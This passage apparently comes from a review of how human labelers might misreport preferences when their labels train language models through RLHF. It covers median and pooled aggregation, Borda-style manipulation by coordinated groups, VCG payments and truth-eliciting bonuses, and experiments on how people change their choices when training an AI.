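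The preprint's bound on the welfare lost by using a median is too optimistic. The proof assumes that the median converges to the average for any distribution of weights without heavy tails, which is false for lopsided distributions. Suppose 60 percent of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 percent give it a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so the welfare-maximizing policy includes the feature. The median is −1, so the algorithm leaves it out, even with a million labelers. The claim that the algorithm converges to the best policy therefore needs a further condition, such as symmetric preferences.

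The preprint contains no experiments, so it gives no indication of how much a labeler could gain with a real language model.

### When each label is a vote

The pessimistic median needs enough labels from each person to estimate that person's weights. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels and ignores who provided them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that under some conditions this simpler method gives labelers no reason to lie. Rewards must again be weighted sums of known features, and the model must face the same mix of comparisons in use as in training. The model must also keep choosing at random between the two responses, with probabilities given by the formula above.

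Fitting a reward model to the pooled labels then has the same effect on each person, on average, as a lottery in which the model picks a labeler at random for each prompt and copies that person's choice. If labelers consistently choose what they prefer, each label is a vote, and a false label can only raise the chance of the response that the labeler likes less, however many labelers there are.

If honest labelers are inconsistent, as the formula assumes, a labeler gains slightly by exaggerating. Suppose 60 percent of labelers mildly prefer response A, with a reward gap of 1, and 40 percent strongly prefer B, with a gap of 4. The table shows how often the model gives A.

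| Labelers | Most that one of A's supporters can add by always choosing A | All choose as the formula predicts | All always choose their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 points | 45% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.027 points | 45% | 60% |

As with averaging on a bounded scale, each person's influence vanishes as the number of people grows, but the combined shift remains. Few people would call this lying, since everyone chooses the response they prefer, but it removes the model's only information about how much they care.

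Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery can lose an arbitrarily large share of achievable welfare because it ignores how much people care. This can happen when a small group cares intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They then used real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, the last with 2,387 annotators, to calculate the loss. It was limited in all four cases because the preferences didn't follow this extreme pattern. The calculation treats the recorded choices as honest, so it doesn't measure how much people lie.

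The incentive to lie returns if the developer trains the model to give only the highest-scoring of several responses. Pooled labels then work like the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a proof that labelers may gain by misreporting. Suppose 51 of 100 labelers rank three responses B, A, C and the other 49 rank them A, B, C. If everyone labels every pair honestly, B wins 151 comparisons and A wins 149. If three of A's supporters falsely choose C over B, B drops to 148 and the model gives A. With 1,000 labelers in the same proportions, 21 of A's supporters would have to lie. No single labeler can change the result in either case, but a coordinated 2 or 3 percent can. The paper suggests three defenses: voting rules that are harder to manipulate, reward models that represent different groups of people separately, and labels that carry more information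 than a simple choice.

Attempts to protect minorities can also create new reasons to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe policies that maximize total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum, such as being no worse off than with a model that chooses at random. They don't claim that these policies are strategy-proof. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common. On the first, 999 labelers want response A and one wants B, while on the second everybody wants B. If the dissenter cares equally about both kinds, a policy that follows the majority leaves them exactly at that minimum. If they claim to care only about the disputed prompts, the guarantee forces the model to give B half the time on those prompts. The dissenter is free-riding, as voters can when maximin decides several issues, and the lie works just as well with a million labelers.

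### Paying for honest labels

A developer with money to spend can charge labelers for the harm their reports do to others, as in the tax that Green and colleagues studied. Economists call the general version the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. In the verse example, the false claim harms the other nine labelers by a total of about 9, so the tenth labeler, who gains only 0.01 from the claim, would owe about 9.

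*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers groups that each submit a whole reward model to a developer who wants to maximize welfare. Without payments, a group that gives every response a positive value but prefers some to others has a false report that serves it better than the truth, whatever the other groups submit. The paper therefore studies payments to make groups report honestly.

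VCG normally needs each party's full utility function, which labelers can't easily write down. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate it from pairwise choices instead. They study resource allocation, such as when a grid operator pays households to shift their electricity use. Each household answers K comparisons, and the operator uses the estimated costs to choose the allocation and the payments. With high probability, no household can gain more than order d/√K by answering falsely, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of households.

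As with the pessimistic median, the incentive to lie shrinks when each person gives more answers, but not when more people take part. With payments, however, the upper bound on the average loss per household grows only logarithmically with the number of households, without the extra factor of n in the median's bound. VCG also accounts for how much people care, so it doesn't sacrifice a minority with intense preferences. But the parties must be willing to trade money for outcomes. That is normal in an electricity market, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical for RLHF.

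*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) applies payments after training, when several parties' models jointly write a text. It assumes that the people whose labels trained those models were honest, so its payments don't prevent false labels.

Other schemes pay for the labels themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which reward honest subjective answers when nobody can check them. The truth serum pays more for an answer that turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. The payment has to outweigh whatever the labeler would gain by steering the model. In the pooled case, a labeler's influence falls as 1/n, so a small bonus may be enough in a large group, though perhaps not for a labeler who cares about the model's effect on millions of users.

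Hidden checks can encourage labelers to make an effort but are less useful against steering. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers annotators who correct an AI system's output and may be tempted to approve it without reading it. The employer plants tasks with known errors and rewards annotators who find them, which works as long as annotators can't be certain which tasks are checks. But when a labeler compares two acceptable responses, there is no known error to find. A labeler who wants to steer the model can work carefully, pass every check and still label falsely wherever the answer is a matter of opinion.

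### How people act when their choices train an AI

Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the possibility that labelers misreport to promote narratives they favour, but do not claim to have observed it. The closest experimental evidence comes from games about money.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. They changed their behaviour to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. They kept this up in a later round that they knew would not train anything.

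WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of only $1 to $6. It also says that the researchers didn't ask about motives, and that participants may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The experiments therefore show that people choose differently when they know they are training an AI, but not that they deliberately misreport their preferences.

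Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, trained an algorithm on the choices of one, two or 100 participants. Each participant made 30 choices about how to divide money with another person. The algorithm then predicted a 31st choice, which determined half of their total payoff. Participants chose significantly more selfishly when they shared the training with one or 99 others than when they trained the algorithm alone.

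Participants with less influence over the 31st choice may have taken more money in the first 30 to make up for it, or because they felt less responsible for what the algorithm did. To separate these explanations, Klockmann and colleagues had other participants each train an algorithm alone, but the algorithm decided a different pair's payoffs. These participants had no financial stake in the training, yet they were about as generous as those who trained an algorithm for themselves. This suggests that participants with less influence took more because they felt less responsible. The experiment can't show which choices reflect people's true preferences, but it suggests that adding labelers can change the labels even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model.
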